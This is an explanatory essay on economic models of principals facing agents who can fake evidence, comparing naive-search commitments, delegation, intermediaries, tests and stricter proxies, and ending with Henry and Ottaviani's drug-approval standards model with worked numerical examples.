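At σ = 0, S and T coincide and the two slopes are the same. The prosecutor therefore loses almost the same amount from a little manipulation with or without the promise. If one officer in a hundred is manipulative, the soft deadline comes almost a week before the hard one, but she loses only 0.00024 in equilibrium. The promise would reduce that loss to 0.00023.

The gap between the two payoffs widens as manipulation becomes more common. In the example, the prosecutor's payoff is 0.800 with full information, 0.669 in the first best and 0.600 without search. In the first best, searching adds 0.069, about a third of what full information would add. The last two columns of the table show the share of this gain that she keeps.

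| Probability that the officer is manipulative | Equilibrium payoff | Naive search payoff | Gain from the promise | Share kept in equilibrium | Share kept with naive search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.666 | 0.667 | 0.001 | 96% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 0.656 | 0.662 | 0.006 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.622 | 0.655 | 0.033 | 32% | 80% |
| 0.69 (the threshold σ̄) | 0.600 | 0.653 | 0.053 | 0% | 77% |
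| 1 | 0.600 | 0.646 | 0.046 | 0% | 67% |

Just below the threshold, an extra percentage point of suspicion lowers her payoff by about 0.0032 in equilibrium and by about 0.0002 with the promise. In the last row, she is certain that the officer will fake a report if he has to. She still keeps two thirds of the first-best gain because he waits 2.23 months for real evidence before faking a report.

Boleslavsky sums up the result by saying that the principal would like to pretend that manipulation is impossible when its probability is relatively low. That is true, but it could mislead readers about when committing to naive search is most useful. A prosecutor who trusts nearly all her officers gains little from the commitment. It helps most around the point where she would otherwise have given up on searching.

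The officers gain too. At σ = 0.3, a manipulative officer gets 0.596 under the promise and 0.575 in equilibrium. A normal officer, who never fakes anything, gets 0.585 instead of about 0.572, because the prosecutor no longer drops cases early for fear that the officer is manipulative. Nobody in the model is worse off, but suspects are not players in it, so the slight increase in innocent people charged counts only through the payoff of 0 that both players get from charging them. Someone who thinks a wrongful charge is much worse than that should raise θ, the value of dropping a case relative to a charge, and this can reverse the result.

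### When she should not make the promise

Above σ̄, the prosecutor's alternative to naive search is worth the same as dropping the case on the first day. The promise is better than that as long as what she gains from an honest search exceeds what she expects to lose to a fake at the deadline. This gives an upper cutoff of

(first-best payoff − θ) / (D(T)(θ − μ)),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The cutoff is always above σ̄, since the promise is still strictly better at σ̄ itself.

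In the example the cutoff is 0.069/0.023, or about 3. This is above 1, so she should make the promise however suspicious she is. The cutoff is below 1 only when a naive search with an officer who is certain to fake would be worse than no search. This tends to happen when θ is well above μ, because a large difference makes each fake more harmful. A high θ also makes her first-best search shorter and less valuable, so more files reach the deadline without real evidence.

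Suppose dropping the case is worth 0.70 to her instead of 0.60. In the first best, she then searches for only 1.52 months and gains 0.028 from it. A fake at the deadline lowers her payoff by 0.064 if the officer is certain to be manipulative, so the cutoff for naive search is a probability of about 0.43 that the officer is manipulative. Equilibrium search becomes worthless at a much lower probability, σ̄ = 0.18. Between 0.18 and 0.43, searching is worthwhile only if she commits to the naive rule, and above 0.43 she should drop the case at once. If she were certain that the officer was manipulative, naive search would give her 0.663, less than the 0.70 from dropping the case immediately.

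So although she can follow the rule without knowing σ, she may need a rough idea of σ to decide whether to adopt it.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The model assumes the officer incurs no direct loss from faking. If he did, he would still fake at T as long as the loss was less than μ − β, his gain from getting a charge instead of a dropped case (0.05 in the example). With a larger loss he would never fake, and the prosecutor would get her first best without any promise. A small loss doesn't change the officer's equilibrium strategy, so the prosecutor's equilibrium payoff is also unchanged and the comparison still holds.

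Boleslavsky and Taylor reach a similar answer in their model of fake projects, where faking does carry a cost. There, a principal who can commit fully gets the dishonest agent to fake at one specific time and promises to approve what he submits. (She also does something less naive with earlier projects, which belongs with the discussion of better commitments.)

The result is less robust when an agent can choose how much to manipulate. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), a decision maker makes an allocation based on data that the agent can distort. The more weight she puts on the data, the more the agent distorts it and the less informative it becomes. She therefore benefits from committing to respond less to the data than she would in equilibrium, whereas a naive searcher responds to every report, including one she knows is fake.

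The two recommendations differ because the agents respond to the rule in different ways. Boleslavsky's officer either fakes a complete report or does nothing, and he loses nothing by faking. The prosecutor's rule mainly affects when he fakes. If she announced that she would be sceptical of late reports, he would fake earlier, when the search was still worth more to her. Another kind of agent inflates his figures by an amount that depends on the reward, and naive trust would encourage him to inflate them more.

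The officer also meets the prosecutor only once. Boleslavsky suggests that an agent who expects to deal with other principals later may fake less, to avoid revealing that he can. Committing to naive search strengthens this concern, because a favourable report at exactly T reveals that he can fake. In equilibrium, fake reports are harder to identify. When σ is 0.3, about two in five of the favourable reports that arrive after a month and a half are real.

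An officer with a career to protect might therefore prefer to fake at a less conspicuous time even under the promise, which would make early reports unreliable. In the main example, the prosecutor would still search naively with an officer she knew to be manipulative, since 0.646 is more than 0.600, so he has little to fear from being found out unless she can punish or replace him. If dropping a case were worth 0.70 to her, she would stop searching with him. Boleslavsky leaves repeated dealings for future work.

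The model also assumes that the officer knows no more about the suspect than the prosecutor does. If he had a private hunch, then the surer he was of the suspect's guilt, the less he would expect to learn from real news and the sooner he would want to charge. In the example, an officer who privately put the probability of guilt above about 57% would no longer wait for T. At 70%, he would fake a report after 1.3 months. Early reports would then include fakes, and silence would be a sign of innocence because it would suggest that the officer had no strong suspicion.

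This need not hurt the prosecutor. An officer who knew the truth would fabricate evidence only against the guilty and would do so on the first day, which is ideal for her in this model. But the proof of Proposition 4 no longer applies, and whether she gains or loses from naive trust depends on how accurate the officer's hunches are.

In *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, the agent has private information, manipulation is costly, and news arrives gradually. Naive search has no obvious counterpart in this setting because there is no single last report that the principal could make a promise about. The paper finds that too much transparency can inhibit learning because it changes how much the agent manipulates.

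The officer's reply depends most on the assumption that he wants a longer search than the prosecutor does. Suppose dropping the case were worth only 0.20 to him, below the 0.33 that this assumption requires in the example. His own first-best search would then last 1.39 months, and under the promise he would fake a report at that point. He would do so because he had waited long enough, and the promise does not remove that motive. It removes only the fear of being too late, by binding the prosecutor to wait until 2.23 months.

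With σ = 0.3, naive search would then give the prosecutor 0.657. We don't yet know whether this beats the equilibrium, because Boleslavsky has not solved for the equilibrium in this case, so we can only compare it with no search. If dropping the case were worth just 0.10 to her agent, he would fake on the first day, and promising naive search would give her 0.618 at σ = 0.3. That is still more than the 0.600 she would get without search, but her payoff would fall below 0.600 once the probability of manipulation passed about 0.41.

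## Handing the decision to the agent or to an intermediary

A prosecutor who commits to naive search keeps the decision but promises to make it in a way she may regret. Boleslavsky also considers having her give the decision to the officer, or to an intermediary whose preferences lie between hers and his.

### Giving the officer full control

Suppose the prosecutor lets the officer decide both how long to wait and whether to charge. The officer no longer has to persuade anyone, so he has no reason to fake a report. He waits until his own first-best deadline, T_A, acts on any real news, and charges the suspect if none arrives.

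For the prosecutor, this goes wrong in two ways. The officer waits longer than she would, and he then charges where she would drop the case. Her payoff is

∫ exp(−ρs) g(s) (μ + (1 − μ)θ) ds + exp(−ρT_A) (1 − G(T_A)) μ,

where the integral runs from 0 to T_A. That equals her payoff from a first-best search lasting until T_A, minus exp(−ρT_A) × (1 − G(T_A)) × (θ − μ).

In the running example, T_A is 2.64 months and the transfer gives her 0.649, which is 0.020 less than her first best. Nearly all the loss comes from the charge at the end. The extra 12 days of waiting add less than 0.001 to the loss.

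The probability of manipulation, σ, does not appear in the formula because an officer who controls the decision charges without real evidence whether or not he could have faked it. Under naive search, she does so only if the officer is manipulative. When the officer decides, about 257 of 1,000 files reach his deadline without real evidence, and he charges the suspect in all of them. About 129 of those suspects are innocent, compared with 43 under naive search when σ is 0.3.

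### When the transfer is worth making

Boleslavsky calls the conflict of interest severe if the prosecutor would rather drop the case on the first day than hand it over, and mild otherwise. In a severe conflict she should never hand the case over, since she can always get θ on her own.

In a mild conflict, the transfer beats the equilibrium once σ passes a threshold below σ̄, the level at which equilibrium search becomes worthless (Proposition 5). The equilibrium payoff falls continuously from the first best to θ as σ rises from 0 to σ̄. The payoff from the transfer is constant and lies between these two values, so the equilibrium payoff must fall below it before σ reaches σ̄. In the example, the threshold is about 0.40.

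Whether the conflict is "mild" or "severe" depends much more on the prosecutor's payoff from dropping the case than on the officer's, β, so the terms do not simply measure how far apart their preferences are. In the example, β affects only how long the officer waits, and the transfer gives the prosecutor between 0.646 and 0.649 for every value of β that the model allows. If her own payoff from dropping the case is 0.70 instead of 0.60, the transfer gives her 0.683 and the conflict is severe. A transfer is never worthwhile in a severe conflict, but promising naive search still helps this prosecutor as long as σ is below 0.43.

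### Why an officer who knows no more gets the decision

Economists usually justify delegation by saying that the agent knows more, or would learn more if he had the power to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal and an agent each investigate a set of possible projects and learn either everything about them or nothing. If only the agent is informed, the principal approves whatever he proposes, so he has real authority. If she is informed too, she overrules him and picks her own favourite.

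The agent is less willing to investigate when the principal can overrule him. Suppose she is informed half the time, and her favourite project is worth 40% as much to him as his own. If she has formal authority, his discovery matters only when she has learned nothing, so on average it is worth 50% of his favourite project's value to him. If he has formal authority, a discovery always lets him choose his favourite. Without one, he would rely on her suggestion, which is worth 20% on average, so the discovery adds 80%. Giving him authority therefore makes him investigate more, but she loses control over the choice.

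Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, considers an agent who is already better informed than the principal and may distort what he tells her. She prefers to let him decide if their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that in the standard model the agent's bias damages his messages far more than his decisions, but that the comparison can go either way if the size of the conflict depends on what he privately knows.

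Neither argument applies to the police officer. He knows no more about the suspect than the prosecutor does, and real evidence arrives equally fast whoever is in charge. She gives him the decision because he can spoil the evidence and will have no reason to once he has control. Boleslavsky concludes that a credible threat of manipulation gives the agent "outsized influence". In all the models, the principal's power to decide reduces the quality of her information.

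This could give officers a reason to seem dishonest. Suppose the prosecutor can't make the naive-search promise and hands over the decision when her suspicion, σ, exceeds 0.40. A manipulative officer gets about 0.564 if σ is just below that threshold and 0.597 if it is just above. Even an officer who could prove his honesty would get only 0.585. Boleslavsky's model takes σ as given, so it does not cover an officer who deliberately builds a bad reputation.

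### Choosing between the transfer and the promise

If the prosecutor can commit to either naive search or handing over the decision, naive search is better for her until σ reaches about 0.89, above which handing over the decision is better.

To see why, suppose the officer is certain to be manipulative. If no real evidence arrives, the search ends in a charge under both arrangements. The only difference is that this happens after 2.23 months with naive search and 2.64 months with the transfer.

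The earlier deadline is best for a search that ends with a dropped case. When the search will end in a charge anyway, the prosecutor wants it to last longer. Delay costs her ρμ, or 0.05 a month, instead of 0.06. Real news now helps her by showing that a suspect is innocent, which saves her from a mistaken charge. That is worth θ(1 − μ)H(t), or 0.3H(t) a month, compared with 0.2H(t) in her first best. At 2.23 months, when H(t) is 0.30, waiting brings in 0.09 a month and costs 0.05. She would like to continue until H(t) has fallen to

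ρμ / (θ(1 − μ)),

which is about 0.17 in the example and takes 3.00 months. The officer's deadline is too early for her, but it is better than 2.23 months.

The same holds throughout Boleslavsky's model. Because dropping a case against an innocent suspect is worth more to the prosecutor than to the officer, she would wait even longer than he does if both had to end with a charge. So when manipulation is certain, the transfer always beats naive search. (A promise with a later deadline would remove this advantage, but it would no longer be naive search.)

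### Appointing an intermediary

The prosecutor could also appoint an intermediary for whom dropping the case is worth θ_I, a little less than θ. Boleslavsky's example is a grand jury that decides whether to indict and puts slightly less weight than the prosecutor on the opportunity cost of a trial. The officer can still fake evidence, so the equilibrium is the same as before, with θ_I in place of θ.

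The intermediary is willing to wait longer than the prosecutor, so both deadlines are later. The prosecutor benefits from the later soft deadline because nobody fakes anything before it. But between the two deadlines, waiting and dropping the case are equally good for the intermediary. The prosecutor values dropping the case more than the intermediary does, so every further day of search in that period makes her worse off.

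The table shows how these effects add up in the example when σ is 0.3. The first row is the equilibrium in which the prosecutor decides for herself.

| Decision maker's payoff from dropping the case | Soft deadline, in months | Hard deadline, in months | Prosecutor's payoff if the search stopped at the soft deadline | Prosecutor's actual payoff | Lowest belief in guilt after a favourable report |
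| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.23 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 67% |
| 0.58 | 1.25 | 2.35 | 0.662 | 0.660 | 64% |
| 0.55 | 1.64 | 2.51 | 0.667 | 0.662 | just over 60% |
| 0.53 | 1.94 | 2.62 | 0.669 | 0.662 | 57% |

Whenever σ is below σ̄, the prosecutor gains by appointing an intermediary whose θ_I is close enough to θ (Proposition 6). This is not obvious, because when the bias is small, the benefit and the harm are both roughly proportional to it.

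The proof depends on when the fakes arrive. A manipulative officer always plans to fake before the hard deadline, so σ determines the total amount of faking. An intermediary loses less from a fake than the prosecutor would and gains more from real evidence of guilt, so fakes must be more frequent to keep the intermediary indifferent. For example, when the hazard rate of real news is 0.5, fakes arrive at a rate of 0.59 a month if θ_I is 0.58, compared with 0.40 if the prosecutor decides. At the higher rate, the same total takes less time, so faking can begin later.

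In effect, some of the faking moves from the soft deadline to later dates. A fake harms the prosecutor only if the file is still open when the officer sends it. By the later dates, real evidence has settled some files and the intermediary has closed others, so the delayed faking does less harm. Promising to search naively helps the prosecutor for a similar reason.

To put this in symbols, let Q(t) be the expected harm, as of the first day, from a fake planned for time t:

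Q(t) = exp(−ρt) (1 − G(t)) (1 − σF_A(t)) (1 − F_P(t)) (θ − μ).

Let h(t) be the change in the rate of fakes per unit increase in θ_I. Starting from θ_I = θ, a small increase in θ_I changes the prosecutor's payoff at the rate

∫ (Q(S) − Q(t)) h(t) dt,

where the integral runs from the soft deadline, S, to the hard deadline. Q falls over time, so the first factor is positive, and h is negative. The integral is therefore negative, which means that lowering θ_I slightly raises her payoff.

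### Would she overrule the intermediary?

By Proposition 6, the prosecutor also never wants to overrule the intermediary's action if the bias is small enough. The intermediary charges only after a favourable report, which in equilibrium always puts the probability of guilt some way above θ_I. If θ is close to θ_I, the report is convincing enough for the prosecutor too. In the table, she would object to some charges only when θ_I is 0.53, because the least credible reports then leave the probability of guilt below the 60% she needs. She never objects when the intermediary drops a case.

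But she does object to the timing. If θ_I is 0.58, she loses about 0.02 a month at first by waiting past the soft deadline, so she would like to take the file back and close it. If the officer expected her to do this, he would again have a reason to fake before her deadline.

The grand jury is therefore a good example only if the jury controls how long the search lasts. If it only votes on the files the prosecutor brings, she still decides how long to wait for evidence, and the officer still has to worry about her patience.

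Intermediaries play a related role in the older models. Aghion and Tirole suggest that company owners let managers whose objectives lie between those of owners and employees make decisions that affect employees, because employees show more initiative when they have less to fear from whoever decides. In a working-paper version of the later article, Dessein (2000) finds that intermediaries can limit the principal's loss of control while preserving enough communication.

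### What each arrangement demands

The next table compares the prosecutor's payoffs in the example, using an intermediary for whom dropping the case is worth 0.55.

| Probability that the officer is manipulative | Equilibrium | Intermediary | Naive search | Full transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.656 | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.649 |
| 0.6 | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.649 |
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.634 | 0.651 | 0.649 |
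| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 if the intermediary stops at once | 0.646 | 0.649 |

When σ is 0.8, the prosecutor would gain nothing by searching herself, but this intermediary's search remains worthwhile until σ passes 0.96. However, when σ is 0.6 or 0.8, the prosecutor would want to overrule the intermediary's charges on the least credible reports. To avoid that temptation, she would need an intermediary whose view is closer to her own.

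Naive search requires the prosecutor to keep a promise that she expects to cost her 0.1 whenever a favourable report arrives at the deadline.

Boleslavsky describes handing the decision to the officer as more straightforward, since the prosecutor can step back and does not have to pretend that all news is real. This assumes that she can't take the decision back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays with the boss. On their view, delegation can only be informal, and it lasts only if the continuing relationship gives the boss a reason to respect it.

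If they are right, the transfer is also a promise, and it is harder to keep. The prosecutor would want to overrule the officer in all 257 of the 1,000 files that reach his deadline without evidence. With naive search and σ at 0.3, she has to go along with only 86 fake reports. Keeping a veto would not help, because the officer would again need a report that she believes. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

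The principal might also be unwilling to give up control. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) studies superiors who enjoy making decisions and may fail to delegate even when uninformed. In the laboratory experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, participants acting as managers often kept the decision and relied on messages from better-informed workers. Closer alignment of interests did not reliably make them more willing to delegate. Keeping control hurt them less than standard theory suggests, because the workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the managers'.

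Following every report is already the intermediary's best reply, so the intermediary doesn't need to promise to believe the reports. The prosecutor's difficulty is finding someone with the right preferences and making sure the officer knows what they are. The intermediary also needs to know more than a naive searcher does, including σ and the officer's payoffs. After the soft deadline, the prosecutor has to leave the file alone, although she would rather close it.

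## Commitments that do better than naive search

In naive search, the prosecutor waits 2.23 months because that would be the best deadline if she always dropped the case after a search with no news. When the officer is manipulative, such a search ends with a charge instead, so 2.23 months is no longer the best deadline.

### A later deadline

Suppose she still promises to act on every report, but picks the deadline with fakes in mind. If it is no later than 2.64 months, when the officer himself would want to stop, a manipulative officer waits for the deadline and then fakes a report. When no real news has come by then, she charges with probability σ and drops the case otherwise. On average, that is worth

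d = θ − σ(θ − μ).

In the proof that gives each player's first best, Boleslavsky allows for any payoff at the end of the search, so we can use the same method with d, although the paper doesn't do this calculation. Waiting now costs her ρd per unit of time. Real news gives her μ + (1 − μ)θ on average instead of d, a gain of μ(1 − θ) + σ(θ − μ). She should therefore stop when the hazard rate has fallen to

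ρd / (μ(1 − θ) + σ(θ − μ)).

When σ is zero, this is her first-best cutoff. As σ rises, the cutoff falls and the deadline moves later, towards the 3.00 months that would suit her if every search without news ended in a charge.

A deadline beyond 2.64 months would only make her wait longer on the files of normal officers, because a manipulative officer would fake at 2.64 months anyway. Her best deadline is therefore the earlier of the formula's deadline and the time at which a manipulative officer would fake. In the example, the faking time is earlier once σ is above about 0.48.

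| Probability that the officer is manipulative | Best deadline, in months | Payoff from naive search | Payoff with the best deadline | Payoff from full transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.33 | 0.6668 | 0.6668 | 0.6486 |
| 0.3 | 2.50 | 0.6622 | 0.6626 | 0.6486 |
| 0.6 | 2.64 | 0.6554 | 0.6565 | 0.6486 |
| 0.8 | 2.64 | 0.6508 | 0.6526 | 0.6486 |
| 1 | 2.64 | 0.6462 | 0.6486 | 0.6486 |

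The gains are small. When σ is 0.3, the better deadline recovers about a twentieth of the payoff she loses to fakes under naive search. Real news comes slowly after two months, so eight more days of waiting change little. She also has to estimate σ and know the officer's payoffs to find the better deadline. I doubt many prosecutors would think it worth the effort, at least when σ is low.

### Keeping the decision

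A full transfer beats naive search when σ is above 0.89, but only because the officer's deadline is later. The prosecutor can adopt that deadline without giving up the decision.

Suppose she promises to act on all news until his preferred deadline, T_A. Real news then arrives at the same times as under a full transfer and leads to the same decisions. The two arrangements differ only when no real news has come by T_A and the officer is normal. He would charge, whereas she drops the case. The promise is therefore better for her by

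(1 − σ) × exp(−ρT_A) × (1 − G(T_A)) × (θ − μ).

This is positive when σ is below 1 and zero when σ is 1. At σ = 0.3, it is 0.014. So a prosecutor who can make either commitment never does better by giving up the decision.

### When the agent is in a hurry

So far the principal has promised to believe everything she receives. In Boleslavsky and Taylor's model of fake projects, she does best by committing to be less trusting. She wants to approve a real project and reject a fake. An ethical agent submits only a real project, which takes an uncertain amount of time to produce. A strategic agent, who is impatient for his reward, may also produce a real project, but he can create a fake instantly at some cost.

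A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this changes the problem. Suppose real projects arrive at a rate of 0.25 a month and the agent can submit only once. Approval raises his payoff by 1, a fake lowers it by 0.1, and both players discount at 10% a month. The principal gains 1 from approving a real project, loses 1 from approving a fake and gets nothing if she rejects. The agent is strategic with probability 0.3.

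If she approved everything, the strategic agent would fake on the first day, because 0.9 now is better than the 0.71 he could expect from waiting for a real project. Her payoff would be 0.20, compared with 0.71 if all projects were real.

Without commitment, she would not approve everything, since a submission on the first day would almost certainly be fake. The equilibrium begins with the phase of random faking and random approval, which Boleslavsky and Taylor call the phase of doubt. In the simplified version, she is willing to randomise only if a submission is as likely to be real as fake, so she gains nothing on average from submissions in this phase. The phase lasts 1.43 months, by which time a strategic agent would have submitted something, so she can trust any later submission. Her equilibrium payoff is 0.30, more than she would get by committing to approve everything.

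The police officer waits if the principal promises to believe him, but the same promise makes faking on the first day more attractive to an impatient agent.

### Rejecting projects she knows are real

When the principal can commit fully and promises to approve a fake made at one specific time, any project that arrives earlier is real. Boleslavsky and Taylor find that she still commits to rejecting some of these projects, even though she knows they are real.

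The rejections are there to make the agent wait. Let a(t) be the probability that she approves a submission at time t. In the simplified version, he gains nothing by faking early if a(t) rises at the rate

0.1 × (a(t) − 0.1) − 0.25 × 0.1.

The first term is his loss from delaying his reward for a month. The second is his gain from the chance that a real project arrives and saves him the cost of a fake. The approval probability has to rise quickly enough to make up the difference.

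The best time for the fake is after about 5.3 months. Working backwards from certain approval at that point, she approves 73% of projects submitted on the first day and 87% of those submitted after three months. An agent who has submitted nothing by 5.3 months, real or fake, must be ethical, so she approves everything from then on. Her payoff is 0.52.

She could also prevent all fakes by approving only 35% of submissions throughout the search. But she would then reject almost two thirds of the real projects, and her payoff would be 0.25. Accepting one fake late in the search lets her approve far more real projects before then.

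The promise is unpleasant to keep because before 5.3 months she sometimes has to reject a project she knows is good, and at 5.3 months she has to approve one that is almost certainly fake.

### A cautious proxy, or a test

If the principal can't make such promises, Boleslavsky and Taylor find that she benefits from delegating her authority to a more cautious proxy. In the simplified version, suppose that approving a fake is twice as bad for the proxy as for her. The proxy is willing to randomise only if two submissions in three are real, so the strategic agent has to fake half as often. The phase of doubt lasts twice as long, which gives real projects more time to arrive first, and submissions during that phase now benefit the principal. Her payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

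In the news model, the prosecutor wants the opposite kind of substitute, an intermediary slightly biased towards the officer, because the two agents fake for different reasons. The officer fakes because he expects the prosecutor to close the file, and an intermediary less keen to drop the case is willing to keep it open longer. The impatient agent fakes because approval comes easily, and a stricter proxy tolerates fewer fakes. Both substitutes tend to delay the fakes, which gives real news or real projects more time to arrive.

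The principal is also tempted to interfere for a different reason. The prosecutor disagreed with a slightly biased intermediary about timing, whereas the principal in the simplified project model would want to reverse the proxy's rejections, because she is willing to accept a project with a two-thirds chance of being real.

Boleslavsky and Taylor also show that the principal benefits from the option to run a costly test before she decides. Suppose the test is perfect and costs her 0.2. She is then indifferent between testing a submission and approving it untested when the chance of a fake is 20%, so fakes can make up at most 20% of submissions. She never rejects a real project, and her payoff is 0.48. In this version she tests about 16% of submissions at the start and gradually fewer after that. In Boleslavsky and Taylor's equilibrium, the probability of a test can also rise before it falls.

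| Arrangement in the simplified project model | Principal's payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Promise to approve everything | 0.20 |
| Equilibrium | 0.30 |
| Cautious proxy | 0.36 |
| Costly test | 0.48 |
| Promise to approve a fake at 5.3 months and reject some earlier projects | 0.52 |
| All projects real | 0.71 |

Whether the proxy or the test does better depends on the numbers. A more expensive test would do worse, and a proxy for whom a fake is four times as bad would raise the principal's payoff to 0.40.

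### Doubting late reports in the news model

The prosecutor can also reject some real submissions. Under naive search, she always acts on a last-day report. She would lose less to fakes if she acted on it only nine times in ten, but the officer would then fake a day earlier, when she still acted on every report. To prevent this, she has to lower her probability of acting gradually as the last day approaches.

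The officer will put up with a gradual decline because he values the chance of real evidence. Starting from certainty, the probability that she acts on a report can fall at the rate

(β(1 − μ)H(t) − ρμ) / (μ − β)

without tempting him to fake early. This is also the rate at which she stops at random in equilibrium, and for the same reason.

With σ at 0.3, the best rule of this kind is to act on every report for 2.04 months, then let the probability of acting fall to about 90% by a final deadline of 2.40 months. The officer is indifferent about when to fake during those last eleven days, so she should make the decline very slightly slower to ensure he waits. Among 1,000 files, she turns away about eight of the 82 fakes and only one real report of guilt. Her payoff is 0.6629, compared with 0.6626 from the best deadline alone and 0.6622 from naive search. With σ at 0.6, a rule of this kind gives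 her about 0.6573, compared with 0.6565 from the best deadline alone and 0.6554 from naive search.

Some doubt of this kind always helps if there is any chance the officer is manipulative. If she lowers the last-day probability by a small amount, her gain from fewer fakes is proportional to that amount. Her loss from rejecting reports is smaller, because she needs only a short period of doubt and rejects few reports during it. So promising to act on every report is never her best commitment, whatever the deadline.

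The prosecutor might not be able to keep the better promise. Besides charging suspects on reports she thinks are fake, she would sometimes have to drop the case against someone she knows is guilty because a lottery required it. Few prosecutors would want to defend that in public for a gain of 0.0007 over naive search.

### The best possible rule

These calculations show that naive search can be improved, but they don't identify the best possible rule. The prosecutor could also stop at random, or combine random stopping with doubt about late reports. Boleslavsky's 2023 paper leaves this problem for future work, including the question of how the agent might still gain from the ability to fake news when the principal can commit to her entire strategy. No solution for the news model seems to have been published by late 2026.

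*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2020) solves a related problem, finding the best test when an agent can falsify its inputs. If the person relying on the test can observe the falsification, or the agent can commit to it, the best test gives that person at least half of the full-information payoff. This result does not carry over to the officer, because he fakes in secret. The best test that is immune to falsification is inefficient but leaves the agent better off.

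Clausen (2011) studies contracts with an agent who can counterfeit results, and finds that the best contract deters all fraud and still punishes results that look suspicious. As with the rejected projects, the principal refuses to accept evidence she has every reason to think is genuine, because of what the agent would do if she always accepted it.

In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026), the principal can commit to a contract and pay an agent who alone knows whether he has found anything. The paper shows that the best contract may treat agents who know different things alike, even though the principal would be better off if she could see their findings. The prosecutor cannot pay the officer, so she can influence the officer only through how long she waits and which reports she acts on.

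## Drug approval: committing to a more lenient standard

A drug company that wants approval has to pay for clinical trials, and it can stop at any time. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the company is the agent and the regulator (the "evaluator") is the principal. Stopping the trials is the only way the company can act against the regulator's interests, because everyone sees the results and nobody can falsify them. The regulator too can gain by committing to approve the drug on weaker evidence than she will later want.

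### Beliefs that move up and down

Suppose the evaluator gains 1 from approving a good drug, loses 1.5 from approving a bad one, and gets nothing if she rejects. If the drug is good with probability q, approving it is worth

q − 1.5(1 − q) = 2.5q − 1.5

to her. This is zero at q = 0.6, her break-even belief. In general, the break-even belief is the loss from a bad drug divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a good one.

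The firm gains 1 from approval whether or not the drug works. It also pays for the trials, while the evaluator learns from them for free. Both discount the future.

Trial results arrive continuously and are noisy, so the belief that the drug is good moves up and down, whereas the prosecutor's belief stayed constant until one conclusive report arrived. Research ends when the belief reaches either an upper level S, the approval standard, or a lower level s, where the firm gives up. If the belief starts at q, it reaches S before s with probability (q − s)/(S − s).

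The evaluator's expected payoff is

Ψ × (2.5S − 1.5),

where Ψ is the average discount factor on approval, counted as zero if the firm gives up first. The firm's payoff is Ψ minus the expected discounted cost of its trials. Whatever standard the firm faces, it picks the s that suits it best, and a higher S makes it give up at a higher s.

In this example, the belief that the drug is good starts at 50%, the discount rate is 11% a year, and a year of trials costs the firm 0.33, a third of what approval is worth to it. The trials are informative enough that, if the drug is good and research continues for a year, the belief has an even chance of being above 73% at the end of it. These numbers are invented, and the results below come from putting them into Henry and Ottaviani's formulas.

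| | Approval standard | Firm gives up at | Evaluator's payoff | Firm's payoff | Good drugs approved | Bad drugs approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm makes one request | 60% | 15% | 0 | 0.65 | 93% | 62% |
| Neither side commits | 92% | 41% | 0.13 | 0.02 | 33% | 3% |
| Evaluator commits to a standard | 82% | 28% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 67% | 14% |

### Three regimes and three American laws

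In the first regime, the firm can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request. The evaluator must decide on the evidence she has, so she approves if the belief is at least 60%. The firm knows this and submits as soon as the belief reaches 60%. The evaluator is then indifferent between approving and rejecting, so the research is worth nothing to her.

Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the early twentieth century, when companies could take a drug to market at any time and leave patients and doctors to decide. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 punished adulteration and false labelling, which helped make information about ingredients verifiable. The American Medical Association had set up a council in 1905 to screen drugs. The council could decline to endorse a drug, but it could not demand more research.

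In the second regime, the evaluator can refuse to decide until she sees more evidence, and neither side can make binding promises. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gradually gained the power to ask for more.

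An evaluator with this power always waits until the belief is above 60%. At 60%, approval is worth nothing to her, so she loses nothing by delaying it and may learn something. Even at 82%, where approval is worth 0.56, she loses only about 0.06 by waiting a year. Since she also doesn't pay for the trials, she keeps asking for more until the belief reaches 92%.

The firm foresees this. Suppose disappointing results have lowered the belief to 35%. Even if the firm never gave up, it would have a 58% chance of reaching 60% but only a 38% chance of reaching 92%, which would also take longer. It therefore abandons the drug once the belief falls to 41%, much earlier than under the first regime, and two thirds of good drugs never reach the market.

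In the third regime, the evaluator commits to a standard before research begins. Henry and Ottaviani link this regime to the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which followed the birth defects caused by thalidomide. The amendments let the FDA set standards for each stage of testing, for example by fixing the margin of error in advance.

The model matches history only loosely. In the model, moving from the second regime to the third lowers the standard, but people usually remember the 1962 law as a tightening because companies now had to prove that their drugs worked, not just that they were safe. The model also isolates the effect of announcing a standard in advance, while the law changed several things at once.

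### Why the evaluator gains by asking for less

Let u be the evaluator's payoff. When she commits to a standard, she has to count both its direct effect on u and its effect through the firm's decision to give up:

du/dS = ∂u/∂S + (∂u/∂s) × (ds/dS).

Without commitment, she chooses S as the best reply to a given s, so the first term is zero at the standard she ends up with. In the second term, ∂u/∂s is negative, because she always loses when the firm gives up sooner, and ds/dS is positive. The whole expression is negative, so she gains by lowering S a little. The direct loss from a small cut is second-order, so it shrinks much faster than the cut itself, while the gain from extra research is first-order.

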